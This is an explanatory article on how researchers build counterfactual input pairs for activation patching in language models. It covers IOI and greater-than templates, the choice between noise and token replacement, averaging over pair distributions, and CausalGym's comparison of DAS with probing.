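# Datasets of counterfactual inputs for interpretability: templates, CausalGym, RAVEL, MIB and pairs written by language models

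## What does a pair of inputs reveal when activations are swapped between them?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by the computations inside it. One of its standard experiments is activation patching. A researcher runs a language model on one input, replaces a single internal value with the value from the same part of the model on a different input, and measures how much the output changes. The experiment requires pairs of inputs, and researchers now build thousands of them with sentence templates or language models, some for public benchmarks.

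### Inside a language model

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors. Gaperon-8B, the model that Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) examine in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

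Each layer adds to the vector at a token's position, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Attention heads add information from earlier positions, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) transforms each position separately. Because every contribution stays in the sum, a head in an early layer can influence any later part of the model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the stream as a shared communication channel for this reason. The models in that study have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks.

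After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely continuation. An activation is any intermediate value the model computes before the logits, and a component is any part whose output a researcher can replace: a head, an MLP, a whole layer, or a single direction in a layer's output.

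### Three runs and one number

The base input is the one on which the model runs while one of its activations changes. The counterfactual input supplies the replacement (some papers call it the source). A much-used base input is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the small language model GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". Researchers call the task indirect object identification, or IOI. For the counterfactual input they can change one word, so that the sentence ends "Mary gave the bag to" and the right continuation is "John". The experiment then takes three runs:

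1. Run the model on the counterfactual input and store its activations.
2. Run the model on the base input and record the output.
3. Run the model on the base input again, replace one activation with its stored counterpart, let the later layers compute as usual, and record the new output.

The usual measure of the output is the logit difference, the logit of one answer minus the logit of its rival, here "Mary" minus "John". Suppose that it is +3 on the base input, −2 on the counterfactual input and 0 in the patched run. Dividing the movement by the whole distance between the two inputs gives the normalised effect:

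(base − patched) / (base − counterfactual) = (3 − 0) / (3 − (−2)) = 0.6

An effect of 0.6 means that the patch moved the output 60% of the way to the counterfactual behaviour. An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means that patching this one activation fully reproduced the counterfactual logit difference. A negative effect means that the patch pushed the output further from the counterfactual answer.

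The logit difference has two advantages over the probability of a single answer. A head that raises the logits of all names equally leaves the difference unchanged, so the measure picks out parts of the model that favour one name over the other. The logit difference can also show decreases that probability misses, because probability can't fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, looked for a head in GPT-2 small that earlier work had shown to reduce the model's preference for the right answer. In the run they patched, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. They detected the head with the logit difference but not with probability.

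Either member of a pair can serve as the base, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the choice matters. A patch that breaks a behaviour present in the base run shows that the activation was necessary, while one that restores a behaviour missing from the base run shows that it was sufficient. The two tests can disagree, for instance when components duplicate each other and one intact copy preserves the behaviour. Zhang and Nanda test whether a patch restores the behaviour, so their "corrupted" prompt is the base input and their "clean" prompt is the counterfactual input. The formula for the normalised effect is the same in both directions.

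### Why the pair decides the finding

A model does many things at once on any sentence. In the IOI example, some components respond to the text being English, others to the start of a second clause or to the cue that a name should come next, and only some determine which name. Each group of components that work together is a circuit, and it is hard to study one circuit while all the others are running. A close pair holds the other circuits constant, because the two inputs produce identical activations wherever their difference has no effect, and swapping identical activations changes nothing.

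Nanda's *Attribution Patching* (2023) uses the John and Mary pair to patch the residual stream of GPT-2 small at every layer and position. The effect is zero at all positions before the changed name, because each position attends only to itself and earlier ones, so those activations are the same for both inputs. In the early layers the effect is at the changed name, and around layers 7 and 8 it moves directly to the final position. The sweep shows where the model carries the identity of the repeated name, but not how it recognises the sentence type or comes to expect a name, because both inputs are alike in those respects.

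Swapping activations identifies different components depending on how the sentence was changed. Zhang and Nanda first replaced the second mention of the repeated name with the other name. They detected five heads that help with the task, including only one of the three "name mover" heads, which copy the answer to the output. When they instead replaced the two names in the opening clause with random ones, they detected all three name movers but no other helpful heads, missing the upstream heads that influence the name movers. Both experiments used the same model and task, and measured effects by the logit difference.

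The choice of pair can also separate properties that usually change together. In "John and Mary … John" the answer is Mary, the second name. Changing the sentence to "John and Mary … Mary" makes the answer John, the first name, so both the identity and the position of the answer change. Changing it instead to "Mary and John … Mary" also makes the answer John but keeps the answer in second position, so Heimersheim and Nanda use this pair to trace the answer's identity separately from its position. In their factual example, the base input is "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where the model processes the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates where it processes the language. For multiple-choice questions, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) changes either the letter of the correct option or its content, and notes that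 the counterfactual prompt "essentially defines the task".

### Zeros, averages and noise

Instead of taking a replacement value from a second input, researchers can set activations to zero or to their average over a dataset. *MIB* (2025), the paper behind the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, also describes "optimal ablation", which uses training to find the constant that least reduces the model's performance on the task.

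*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zeroing the head removes both parts. If later layers rely on a constant contribution from the head, this will damage the output even if the head carries no information about the task. Replacing the output with its average removes only the deviation. Swapping in the activation from a counterfactual input also keeps the average, but replaces the deviation with the other input's, and is the only one of the three interventions specific to a chosen property.

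The effect of the choice of replacement activations varies. *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, a 2025 study of how models learn "off-by-one" addition from examples, removed a set of heads by zeroing, by averaging and by a replacement specific to each input. All three methods eliminated the off-by-one answers and restored ordinary addition to 100% accuracy. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked heads in GPT-2 small by the damage caused by removing each one alone, in order to find backup heads, which take over when others fail. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with activations drawn from other prompts and 0.753 with averages. The gap was larger in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), where circuits that kept an accuracy of 0.14 to 0.68 under averaging collapsed almost completely under zeroing in the larger models.

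Researchers can also corrupt a sentence without writing a second one. They add random noise to the embeddings (the initial vectors) of the key tokens, which spoils the information there, and then restore single activations from the intact run. Zhang and Nanda scaled the noise to three times the standard deviation of the embeddings and compared this method with token replacement, which swaps the key word for a similar one. Their comparison remains the standard reference, although its largest model had only 6 billion parameters.

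The factual recall experiment used 145 pairs such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", and restored five adjacent MLP layers at a time in GPT-2 XL. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16. With token replacement, that peak barely stood out, and across window sizes the noise peak was two to five times higher. Earlier work had used noise to argue that models complete factual recall in the middle MLP layers, so part of the apparent concentration there may come from the noise. In addition and subtraction with GPT-J, however, token replacement gave the sharper peaks, by up to a factor of four, and for multiplication the two methods nearly agreed. On a task where the model must complete a year so that it is later than a given one, the methods picked out mostly different heads.

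Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise drives the model into states that never occur on real text. Their evidence, which they call tentative, comes from 500 IOI prompts. On intact prompts, the name movers direct 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. Token replacement preserves this pattern but exchanges the names, while noise splits the attention between them, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other. When they restored the heads that steer the name movers, the normalised logit difference recovered to 1.04 after token replacement but only to 0.49 after noise. They recommend token replacement wherever a suitable word of the same token length exists.

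Researchers who add noise must also choose how much. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, varied the amount from 0.01 to 5 on GPT-2 small and obtained different circuits, whose overlap was least consistent near 0.2. Using a second sentence instead of noise avoids this choice, but researchers still have to choose the sentence.

### From one pair to a family

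A counterfactual family consists of a rule for making pairs of inputs and a distribution over those pairs. The rule determines which property varies. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, implements several such rules. One replaces a named entity with another of the same type, such as one person with another. Another replaces a content word with one of the same part of speech and checks that the new word is still a single token, so that positions in the two inputs line up. The distribution determines which names, objects and sentence frames occur, and how often. According to its published findings, the 2025 BlackboxNLP shared task fixed the counterfactual for every input so that all entrants faced the same comparisons.

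Write e(b, c) for the effect of patching a given component on the pair of base input b and counterfactual input c. The average effect over a family with distribution D is the expectation

E[e(b, c)], where (b, c) is a random draw from D.

Méloux and colleagues define the target of circuit discovery in this form, and researchers estimate it by averaging over a finite sample of pairs. The average depends on both the component and D, so the same component in the same model can have a different value under another distribution. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore limits the conclusion of a patching experiment to "the tested distribution" and advises a further check on prompt families that were not used in the discovery.

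A single pair is a poor estimate of this average, partly because its result depends on the particular words it contains. GPT-2 small has a fixed bias toward "John" over "Mary" that is unrelated to the sentence's grammar, and in Nanda's example this bias accounts for about 1 point of a logit difference of 3. Averaging cancels the bias if the sample also includes the same pair with the two names swapped.

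Effects also vary between pairs in ways that such symmetry does not remove. Méloux and colleagues computed exact effects for the connections between components of GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the mean. With that much variation, an estimate of the mean from one pair is typically off by about half, while an average over 100 independent pairs has a standard error of about 5% of the mean. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) write in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that the field moved from single samples to averages because single samples gave little insight into how a model handles a task as a whole. Their own datasets contain roughly 10,000 samples per task.

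Normalisation can exaggerate a patch's effect when the model hardly distinguishes the two inputs. If their logit differences are +0.2 and −0.1, a patch that moves the first to −0.4 has a normalised effect of 2, and a few such pairs can dominate a mean. Wu and colleagues traced extreme values of a related ratio, the faithfulness score for whole circuits, to samples on which the model's behaviour was weak. Dividing the average change from patching by the average gap between the two inputs' logit differences, instead of averaging the ratios, reduces the problem.

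Average importance across pairs represents the individual pairs better for large components than for small ones. Li and Subramani estimated the importance of components separately for each of 1,000 examples per task, kept the top 10% for each example, and measured what share of these recurred in at least half of the examples. The median share was 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks but only 3.9% for single neurons, so a list of the neurons that matter on average leaves out nearly all of those that matter on a given input.

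## How does one sentence template yield thousands of input pairs?

A program can turn one sentence into thousands by treating some of its words as slots and filling them from lists. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built a dataset this way to study indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. It is now one of the most used datasets in the field. In their example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name, John, is the subject, and the correct next word, Mary, is the indirect object.

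### Filling the slots

One of the templates is "After B and A went to the PLACE, B gave a OBJECT to", where B is the subject's name and A the indirect object's. Each of the dataset's 15 templates also has a version with "A and B", so the subject can come first or second in the opening clause. The names come from a list of 100 English first names, which gives 100 × 99 = 9,900 ordered pairs of different names per template. With 15 templates and two name orders, that makes 297,000 sentences before varying the place and object, which come from a hand-made list of 20 common words.

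If the counterfactual input replaces the second mention of the subject with a third name, there are 98 names to choose from for each sentence, which gives about 29 million pairs in total. Researchers can therefore average over as many pairs as they have the compute to run. But all of these pairs share the same 15 sentence frames, and adding names doesn't remove the frames' peculiarities. Every frame joins the two names with "and", and the second clause is about giving in 13 frames and about saying something in the other two.

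Templates also make hand labelling unnecessary, because the script that fills the slots can record which name is the subject, where it appears and which answer is right. Wang and colleagues scored 100,000 sentences this way. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of them, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Recent work still uses this design. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reuses the 15 templates, balanced between the two name orders. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) pairs sentences from templates in the same two orders. *MIB* contains an enlarged version of the dataset.

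### Several families from one template

Names appear three times in the example sentence, and each rule for changing them produces a different counterfactual family. The table shows four families for the base input "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". "Position" means first or second place in the opening clause.

| Change to the base input | Names in the counterfactual input | Right answer | What differs |
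|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the second "John" with a third name | Mary and John … Bob | None | No name occurs twice |
| Swap the names in the first clause | John and Mary … John | Mary | The subject's position |
| Change the second "John" to "Mary" | Mary and John … Mary | John | The subject's name and position |
| Swap the names and change the second "John" to "Mary" | John and Mary … Mary | John | The subject's name |

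The number of words changed doesn't reliably indicate how many properties change. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" alters one word but two properties, while the family in the last row alters the names in all three slots but only one property, the subject's name.

Replacing the second "John" with a third name helps find components that respond to the repetition itself. The counterfactual input has no right answer, because nothing in it favours Mary over John. The other three families can't reveal a component that only detects whether some name occurs twice, because both inputs in each of their pairs repeat a name.

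For most of their search, Wang and colleagues instead replaced all three mentions with unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". They also used these sentences to compute the average activations that they substituted when removing components. An average over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the information that a name occurs twice, because every such sentence repeats a name.

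Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for exploration, because these narrow down what each component tracks. To confirm a proposed circuit, they advise a wide set of prompts that varies every property the circuit is supposed to use.

### Separating name from position

The circuit that Wang and colleagues propose has 26 attention heads and finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before. Four "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) carry this result to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name mover heads' attention away from John, so they copy Mary.

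The S-inhibition heads could do this with information about the name to avoid (John) or about the position to avoid (the second name). In ordinary IOI sentences both point to the same person. Wang and colleagues therefore built counterfactual inputs that reverse one and preserve the other. They used the three families in the table that keep a repeated name, and added versions with random new names, which contain no information about whether to avoid Mary or John. They replaced the output of all four heads at once and recorded the average logit difference between the base input's right and wrong answers:

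| Names in the counterfactual input | Subject in the same position | Subject in the other position |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject | 3.55 (unpatched) | −0.99 |
| Random new names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Subject and indirect object exchange names | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing only the position lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred the wrong name. Reversing only the name lowered it to 1.77. The six results are close to the sum of two separate effects:

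logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here position is +1 if the counterfactual input preserves the position and −1 if it reverses it. Name is +1 for the same subject, 0 for random names and −1 for exchanged names. Position has more than twice the weight of name. The mean error is about 7% of the unpatched logit difference. The formula has no constant term, and all six measured values are higher than it predicts, by 0.28 on average. A small contribution from other parts of the model that favours the right name would explain this gap.

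The normalised effect is meaningless for the family that swaps the first two names, because both inputs have the answer Mary and the gap between their logit differences is close to zero. Patching the whole residual stream at the final position would leave the answer unchanged, but patching only the four heads reverses it, because their output points to the wrong position in the base sentence. Researchers have to use the raw logit difference for such a family.

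To find where the position information comes from, Wang and colleagues patched the earlier heads that detect the repetition. Patching from inputs with an altered position caused at least 88% of the drop seen when patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching from inputs with different names in the same positions caused less than 8% of that drop. The earlier heads therefore seem to supply the position information but little of the information about names. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives further evidence for the role of the S-inhibition heads, which were the only heads whose output along a direction it examined in the residual stream of GPT-2 small differed between the two name orders.

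Swapping the two names in a template changes their order, the distance between the two mentions of the subject, and whether the subject comes before or after "and", so the swap alone doesn't show which kind of position the model uses. Wang and colleagues patched from sentences with longer openings but the same distance between the two mentions, and the logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. This rules out absolute position, and they suspected that the model uses the distance.

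Later studies describe the information differently. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features. It found features for a repeated name that comes before or after "and". In a test on 200 IOI sentences, *Talking Heads* (2024) isolated a component of one S-inhibition head that indicates whether to avoid the first name or the second. The original templates can't distinguish these two accounts, because their second name always follows "and".

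### A corrupted year in the greater-than task

A counterfactual input doesn't need a rival answer. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studies sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two digits above 32 make a valid end year. The template is "The NOUN lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX", where XX and YY are the first and last two digits of the start year. It gives 92,160 possible sentences from 768 start years and 120 nouns for things that have a duration, such as "war" or "pilgrimage". The main evaluation used 10,000.

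Because so many answers are right, the logit difference between two tokens is not a suitable measure. Hanna and colleagues instead added up the probabilities of all valid end years and subtracted those of all invalid ones:

probability difference = Σ p(y) over y > YY − Σ p(y) over y ≤ YY

The result lies between −1 and 1, and GPT-2 small scored 0.817 on average.

The counterfactual input changes the last two digits of the start year to 01, so 1732 becomes 1701. A component that normally raises the probability of years after 32 will then raise the probability of all years after 01, including the wrong answers from 02 to 32. Every right answer to the base input is also right for the counterfactual input, so the change removes the lower limit on the end year instead of reversing the answer.

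Only a counterfactual start year earlier than the original produces errors. If the counterfactual year were 1756, a patched component would favour years after 56, which are all valid for 1732 too. The probability difference would hardly fall, and an important component could look irrelevant. The start years in the dataset run from 02 to 98, so 01 is earlier than all of them. These pairs isolate components that carry or use the start year, but not components that respond to the mention of a duration or to the need for two digits, since both inputs share those features.

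The number of end years that change from invalid to valid depends on the start year in the base input. It is 97 for a start year of 98 and 2 for a start year of 03. Sentences with later start years therefore probably contribute more to the average effect.

Hanna and colleagues used path patching, which replaces activations only along chosen connections, such as the one from a single MLP to the logits. They found attention heads that carry the start year to the end of the sentence, and MLPs in the last layers that raise the probability of later years. When they gave the parts of the model outside this circuit activations from the 01 inputs, the probability difference was still 0.727. When they instead gave the 01 activations only to the circuit, the difference fell to −0.366, so invalid years received more probability than valid ones.

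The heads attend rather weakly to the start year when it is 01, so the corrupted input changes how strongly they attend to the year as well as which year they carry. Replacing only the inputs that determine where these heads attend reduced the circuit's performance by 15%. The embeddings of 02 to 09 also form a cluster separate from the other years, and 01, which has the same leading zero, may belong to it. A patch from 1701 could therefore have effects that a patch from another early year would not.

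*Beyond Patching* (2026) still uses this design. It changes 1760 to 1701 in the same template and applies the rule to prices, changing 1165 to 1101 in "The price of that table ranges from $ 1165 to $ 11".

### Which words fit a slot

Wang and colleagues chose only names, places and objects that GPT-2's tokenizer turns into one token each. A single-token name has its own logit, which makes the answer easy to score, and replacing it with another single-token name leaves all later words at the same positions. This restriction excludes longer and rarer names, because the tokenizer tends to keep frequent strings whole and split the others. A list made for one model may also fail for another, so *MIB* checks each name with every model in the benchmark, using the prompt "I am" followed by the name.

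Years pose the opposite problem, because Hanna and colleagues needed ones that GPT-2's tokenizer splits into a century and two more digits. The tokenizer turns 1700 into one token, so "17" followed by a separate "00" never occurs in normally tokenized text, and the model doesn't learn to predict it. Hanna and colleagues therefore had to exclude multiples of 100 and years in the 20th century, which are more frequent in text and form single tokens, so their findings concern the less common years.

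The two inputs of a pair also need the same number of tokens. If the counterfactual input has one extra token near the start, its tenth token corresponds to the ninth token of the base input, so a patch at a fixed position inserts the activation of the wrong word. Zhang and Nanda built their 145 factual-recall pairs by searching two existing collections of prompts for pairs with equal length and different answers. This requirement excludes any pair of facts whose names differ in token length, unless another part of the sentence makes up the difference. Words of equal length can still differ in other ways, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* acknowledges that matching words by token length doesn't fully separate the effect of their frequency from that of their other properties.

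Averaging over a dataset at particular positions requires each position to have the same role in every sentence. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) contrasts the two datasets on this point. The greater-than sentences meet this requirement and all have the same number of tokens, so researchers can average them position by position.

The IOI templates differ in length and wording. Wang and colleagues therefore identified by hand five roles that occur in all of them: the indirect object, the first mention of the subject, the token after it, the second mention, and the end of the sentence. Sentences in ordinary text seldom share such a set of roles. When Wang and colleagues replaced activations with averages, they computed each average within one template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

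Even when two sentences have equal length, their positions can be matched in more than one way. Changing "Mary and John" to "John and Mary" moves John from the fourth word of the sentence to the second. A researcher who patches the fourth word replaces John's activation with Mary's, while one who patches "the first mention of the subject" takes John's activation from the second word of the new sentence and inserts it at the fourth word in the original. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* finds the position of each role separately in the two sentences.

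Automatic scoring requires a clear division between right and wrong answers. Hanna and colleagues excluded the highest and lowest usable start year of each century so that every sentence has at least one right and one wrong answer. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) cites IOI's single-token answer and its controlled variation in names, places, objects and sentence structure as reasons for choosing the task. The need for a clear division rules out tasks whose good answers can take many forms, such as summarising a text.

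Scoring only two names also leaves out much of what the model predicts. In the original dataset, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences, but the right name's probability averaged only 49%. *MIB* reports a similar gap for Llama-3.1 8B, a much larger model. Llama ranked the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence, but produced it in only 71% of them when it could output any token.

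## How does CausalGym turn grammar tests into input pairs?

Researchers wrote the IOI and greater-than templates from scratch, each for one behaviour. For grammar, large collections of test sentences already existed. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) converts one of these, SyntaxGym, into templates for counterfactual pairs. It uses the pairs to compare seven methods of finding a single direction in a model's activations that controls a grammatical choice.

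### From test suite to template

SyntaxGym consists of test suites, each for one grammatical feature. A suite has fewer than 50 items, and an item is a small set of sentences that differ only in that feature. One suite tests agreement between a subject and a verb separated by another noun. Each item combines a singular and a plural subject with both "is" and "are", so two of its four sentences are ungrammatical. A model passes if it assigns a higher probability to "is" than to "are" after "The author near the senators", and a higher probability to "are" after "The authors near the senators".

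Arora and colleagues needed grammatical sentences only, and many more of them, because some of the methods train on pairs and need separate pairs for testing. They kept the two grammatical sentences of each item and cut them off before the verb:

- "The author near the senators" → "is"
- "The authors near the senators" → "are"

Both inputs contain the plural "senators" as the nearer noun, so a difference in that noun can't explain why a patch changes the prediction from "is" to "are".

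All items in a suite share the same sequence of regions, in this case a subject, a preposition, a second noun and a verb. Arora and colleagues treated the regions as slots and mixed their contents between items, so the subject of one item can appear with the preposition of another. If 20 items had different words in the first three slots, mixing them would give 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 combinations. The researchers manually removed the options that would have made questionable sentences.

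To make a pair, the program picks two different types for the slot that varies, such as singular and plural, and draws a word and a matching continuation for each type. It fills the remaining slots identically in both inputs. The two subjects need not be forms of the same noun. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, adapted the templates and generated only pairs that differ in the subject's number.

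BLiMP, another collection of grammar tests, has many more examples than SyntaxGym, but its pairs contrast a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. A pair like "The author near the senators is" and "The author near the senators are" would be identical before the verb, so a patch there would have no effect.

### Twenty-nine tasks

SyntaxGym had 33 suites. Arora and colleagues dropped two that yielded no grammatical pairs and merged six suites on reflexive pronouns into three, which left 28. They also added a task on pronoun gender. The table gives one example from each group, with the two versions of the varying slot in brackets.

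| Group | Tasks | Example | Continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 4 | The [guard / guards] behind the managers | is / are |
| Licensing | 7 | [No / The] consultant that has helped the taxi driver has shown | any / some |
| Garden path effects | 6 | While the students dressed [comma / no comma] the comedian | was / for |
| Gross syntactic state | 4 | [While the / The] lawyers lost the plans | they / full stop |
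| Long-distance dependencies | 8 | I know [that / what] the uncle grabbed | him / full stop |

The licensing tasks concern words that depend on an earlier one, such as "any", which needs a negation or a similar context. Garden path sentences are easy to misread at first. Without the comma, "the comedian" looks like the object of "dressed". The fourth group tests whether the sentence still needs a main clause. In the last example, "what" is already the object of "grabbed", so the place after the verb must stay empty. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place the gap.

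For each task, the program samples 200 training pairs and adds a copy of each with the base and counterfactual swapped, which makes 400. It makes 100 test pairs from 50 in the same way and resamples any sentence that already occurs in the training set. The training and test sentences still share a template and word lists.

### Patching a single direction

Earlier examples replaced a component's whole output. CausalGym's main experiments replace only its value along one direction. Let h(b) and h(c) be the activations for the base and counterfactual inputs, and let a be a vector of length 1. The patched activation is

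h(b) + (a·h(c) − a·h(b)) a

The term in brackets is the difference between the two inputs' activations along a. If h(b) = (2, 1), h(c) = (−1, 4) and a = (1, 0), the patched activation is (−1, 1), with the first number from the counterfactual input and the second from the base. In a real model, a can point in any direction, so it may involve thousands of neurons.

The methods differ in how they choose a. Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts from a random direction and adjusts it until the patch produces the counterfactual answer. It minimises

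−Σ log pₐ(y꜀ | b, c), summed over the training pairs,

where y꜀ is the right continuation of the counterfactual input and pₐ is the model's probability after patching along a. The model itself stays fixed. Arora and colleagues trained each direction for 100 steps with four pairs per step.

The other methods don't use the model's output in training. A linear probe is a classifier trained to tell singular from plural inputs by their activations, and its weights give the direction. Difference in means subtracts the average activation of one class from that of the other, and linear discriminant analysis (LDA) also corrects for how activations vary within the classes. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the main variation in the activations and k-means clustering groups them, both without labels. A random direction serves as a baseline.

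### Measuring the effect

Arora and colleagues measured each patch by its log odds-ratio:

log [ p(y_b | b) / p(y꜀ | b) × pₐ(y꜀ | b, c) / pₐ(y_b | b, c) ]

Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 0.40 and "are" 0.05 on the base input, so the odds are 8 to 1 for "is". After the patch, "is" has 0.10 and "are" 0.30, so the odds are 3 to 1 for "are". The log odds-ratio is log(8 × 3) = log 24 ≈ 3.18.

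This measure is the base logit difference minus the patched one, which is the numerator of the normalised effect. CausalGym doesn't divide it by the gap between the two inputs, so scores can be higher on a task where the model distinguishes the inputs sharply than on one where it barely does.

The researchers patched the residual stream after each layer, at the last token of each region. They took the largest average effect among the regions at each layer, then averaged these values over layers. They reasoned that information from the input must be somewhere in the residual stream at every layer to reach the output. Taking the largest value could inflate the scores, but a random direction scored only 0.03 on Pythia-1b, so the inflation appears small.

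### The effect of a control task

Pythia is a series of models from 2023, all trained on the same text in the same order. Arora and colleagues tested nine of them, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. DAS had the largest effect at every size. On the model with 1 billion parameters, DAS scored 10.74 and probing 3.66, so DAS multiplied the odds by about 46,000 and probing by about 39.

To find out how much of this advantage comes from training on the output, CausalGym adds a control task for each original one. The control task keeps the inputs and their two classes but replaces the continuations with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give". In the pronoun task, for example, "he" becomes "dog" and "she" becomes "give". A model has no reason to connect a male name with "dog", so a method that finds a direction with this effect is forcing the output. Selectivity is the original effect minus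 the control effect, calculated at each layer and region before aggregating. The table shows the averages for Pythia-1b over all 29 tasks, with replacement of the whole activation for comparison.

| Method | Log odds-ratio | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference in means | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| k-means | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| PCA | 2.07 | 1.78 |
| LDA | 0.29 | 0.36 |
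| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Whole activation | 4.23 | 4.29 |

Once the control is subtracted, probing outperforms DAS in every model with at least 160 million parameters. On Pythia-1b, it leads in 19 of the 29 tasks. DAS also found effects in an untrained copy of Pythia-1b. So if a method is trained on the output that the test pairs measure, a large effect on those pairs doesn't establish that the model itself uses the direction.

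Comparing DAS with replacing the whole activation supports the same conclusion. Replacing the whole activation at one position transfers everything the model has computed there about the counterfactual input, yet DAS had a larger effect in all 29 tasks. The effect of DAS was 5.81 against 4.91 for agreement across a prepositional phrase, and 22.09 against 3.20 in one garden path task. Patching one direction combines the counterfactual input's value along that direction with the rest of the base input's activation, a mixture that neither input produces. The rest of the activation may normally offset part of the change, but here it keeps its base value.

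Changing the continuations gives DAS a new target, but a probe learns only to separate the two classes, which stay the same, so its direction should stay the same too. The control mainly penalises methods that can fit arbitrary outputs, so the reversal doesn't show that probing finds the truer direction.

The control words are also not neutral in every task. Subtracting the control score raises probing's score for the basic cleft task from 5.59 to 11.38, so its patch must have pushed "dog" and "give" the wrong way. This is probably because "What the young man did was" calls for a verb, and "give" is one. The two cleft tasks account for more than half of probing's average gain, but without them probing still leads DAS by 3.86 to 3.33.

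### How the mechanisms change during training

Arora and colleagues used checkpoints, copies of a model saved throughout training, to follow two tasks in Pythia-1b. The first task pairs "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", which allows "any", with "The athlete that loved the ministers has landed", which takes "some". Linguists call words like "any" negative polarity items. In the finished model, information about the negation moves to "that" in the early layers, to "has" in the middle layers and to the main verb in the later ones.

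These stages appeared one after another during training. At step 1,000, patching had an effect at the opening word and the main verb. By step 2,000, it also had an effect at "has" in the middle layers, and by step 3,000, at "that" as well.

The second task pairs "My friend reported who the uncle forged the painting with the help of" with the same sentence using "that" in place of "who". The version with "who" can end there, while the version with "that" needs an object such as "him". At step 2,000, the effect was at "who" or "that", at the following "the" and at the final token. After step 10,000, it also appeared at the main verb. In both tasks, the model first moved information directly from the changed word to the final token and later routed it through tokens in between.

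Arora and colleagues concluded that the mechanisms form in discrete stages rather than gradually. DAS found effects at every checkpoint, so their size is weak evidence, but probing largely agreed with DAS on which positions mattered. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, replaced whole activations at six checkpoints and found that effects in two filler-gap constructions grew steadily. Both findings can be true, because new positions can become involved while the overall effect grows. The checkpoints in both studies are too far apart to distinguish a jump from a fast rise.

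A model's mechanism can also change after its behaviour has settled. Yao and colleagues followed subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b during training. Accuracy reached 99.0% by step 2,000 and ended at 94.8% after 143,000 steps. Early on, two attention heads in the last layer carried information about whether the subject was singular or plural to the end of the sentence. By step 18,000, a head two layers earlier had become the most important. The same pairs can thus identify different components at different checkpoints.

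### Limits of the benchmark

CausalGym's sentences are all in English. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) tests whether interventions learned in one language work in another. Transfer was significantly stronger between languages than between grammatical phenomena, for both agreement and filler-gap sentences. This held even when the test used correct continuations not seen in training. The advantage over random continuations was consistently significant only for agreement.

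Every property in CausalGym has two values, and every method patches one direction. One direction may not be enough for a property with many values, such as a city's country. RAVEL's Multi-task DAS and the non-linear methods tested on MIB are not limited to a single direction.

CausalGym patches only the last token of each region, so it can pair inputs of different lengths, such as "While the lawyers" and "The lawyers", which token-by-token patching would exclude. But it misses information that the model holds only at an earlier token in the region. The patches apply to the residual stream, so they also don't identify which heads or MLPs put the information there.

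### Transfer between constructions

A direction that works on only one template may depend on that template's words. If it also works on a different construction, the model probably represents something the two constructions share. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) tests this with seven constructions, including questions ("Who did the man like"), clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked") and topicalization ("Actually, the boy the man liked"). All seven have the same sequence of slots, so a direction trained at the verb of one construction can be patched at the verb of another.

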